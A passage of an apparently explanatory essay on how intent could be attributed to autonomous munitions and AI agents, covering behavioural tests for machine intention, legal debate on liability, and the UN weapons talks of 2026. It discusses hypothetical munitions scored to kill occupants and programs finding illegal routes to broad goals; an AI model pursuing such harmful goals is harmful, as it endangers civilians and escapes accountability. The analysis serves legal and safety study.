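If the vehicle turns out to be the fuel lorry, the munition still intended only to destroy a radar, so in legal terms it made a mistake of fact.

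The result changes if the designers give 10 points for killing the people inside and none for radars. An attack that is certain to kill them scores 9, while holding fire would score 10 if they were going to die anyway, so this munition intends the deaths. Both munitions might attack the same lorry in the same way, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from one strike.

The definition is narrower in one respect than Article 30, which treats a person who is virtually certain of a consequence as intending it. Under the definition, the first munition doesn't intend the deaths of the people inside, however certain those deaths are. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* follows criminal law more closely and defines a separate category, oblique intent, for foreseen side effects.

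Real software often has no readable scores. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues develop a related definition of intention for machine-learning systems and use it to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from their behaviour. The basic idea is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. For the river-crossing munition, testers could show it a radar that is already a burnt-out wreck. If the antenna is still standing, the munition will probably attack anyway, because it attacks whatever matches a radar's shape and can't recognise that the radar is already destroyed. If it does attack, then by this test it doesn't intend to destroy radars.

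Filip Cano Córdoba, Samuel Judson and colleagues propose another test in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). They compare how likely a system made an event with the highest and lowest probabilities it could have achieved. Suppose a munition's best strategy for hitting a certain lorry would succeed 95 per cent of the time, its best strategy for avoiding the lorry would still hit it 5 per cent of the time, and the munition actually hits it 86 per cent of the time. Its score is (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.9 out of 1, which is strong evidence that it intended to hit the lorry.

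A munition that mistakes a lorry's folded crane for a radar would get the same score as one that somebody had sent to attack lorries. The researchers therefore also test similar scenarios. If the score falls sharply when testers remove the crane, the munition was responding to the crane. This test is useful to an investigator if the software still exists and nobody has changed it since the strike.

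### Whether a weapon's intention should count in law

Ashton argues that the law needs a definition of intent that applies to programs, because some crimes depend on the reason for an act. A program with a broad goal may find an illegal way to reach it, and without such a definition nobody can instruct it not to intend a crime, or show afterwards that it did. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which don't have minds either, so saying that a munition that meets the definition intended to kill civilians needn't imply that it is conscious.

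On the other side, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) warn in *Of, for, and by the People* that giving artificial systems legal personality would let people use them as shields against liability. A company can at least pay a fine, but a munition has no money and is destroyed in the strike.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) makes the opposite assumption, that AI systems have no intentions, and describes a different loophole. If liability depends on intention, people could escape liability by getting software to do what would be a crime if they did it themselves. Ayres and Balkin would judge such systems by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

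The danger is greater in a criminal trial than in a civil one. A defence lawyer could argue that the munition formed its own intention to attack the lorry, and that this broke the causal link between the commander and the attack, as another person's free decision sometimes does. Stronger evidence that the weapon had intentions would make this defence sound more convincing.

A court can use the tests without accepting that defence. A finding that a munition was pursuing people rather than radars is strong evidence about whoever chose its scores and whoever launched it after seeing how it behaved. The software in the drones over Zaporizhzhia would be evidence of the same kind. The court doesn't have to treat the weapon as a defendant or as an independent person whose choices excuse everyone else. In the case of the lorry, a finding of machine intention wouldn't help the driver's family, because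 it could establish at most that the munition was trying to hit a radar.

A paragraph in the United Nations draft also recognised that responsibility and accountability can't be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March 2026 session, welcomed that paragraph.

### Where the UN talks stand

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of experts adopted a report on three years of sessions, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report lists elements for a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement should be binding.

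The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the elements at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a characterisation of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risks, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had characterised such weapons much as the Pentagon does.

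The final text is weaker than earlier versions. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text now refers only to the law of war, not to international law as a whole. It also drops references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

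The loss of the elements on traceability and on design and development may matter most for the four people at the river. The elements wouldn't have changed the mental element in the Rome Statute, which only the parties to that treaty can amend. But an army that has to keep test results and mission records also keeps evidence of what its commanders and designers knew. Without such records, a prosecutor may be unable to show that the designer hid anything.

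According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and said another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. By then 76 states, including 70 of the convention's parties, supported negotiations on binding rules, Human Rights Watch reports. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

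The review conference ran from 16 November to early on Saturday 21 November. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the effort failed. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

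Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Anews reports that under the new mandate, the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Any state that opposes binding rules can therefore keep contesting them until 2028 and then block them.
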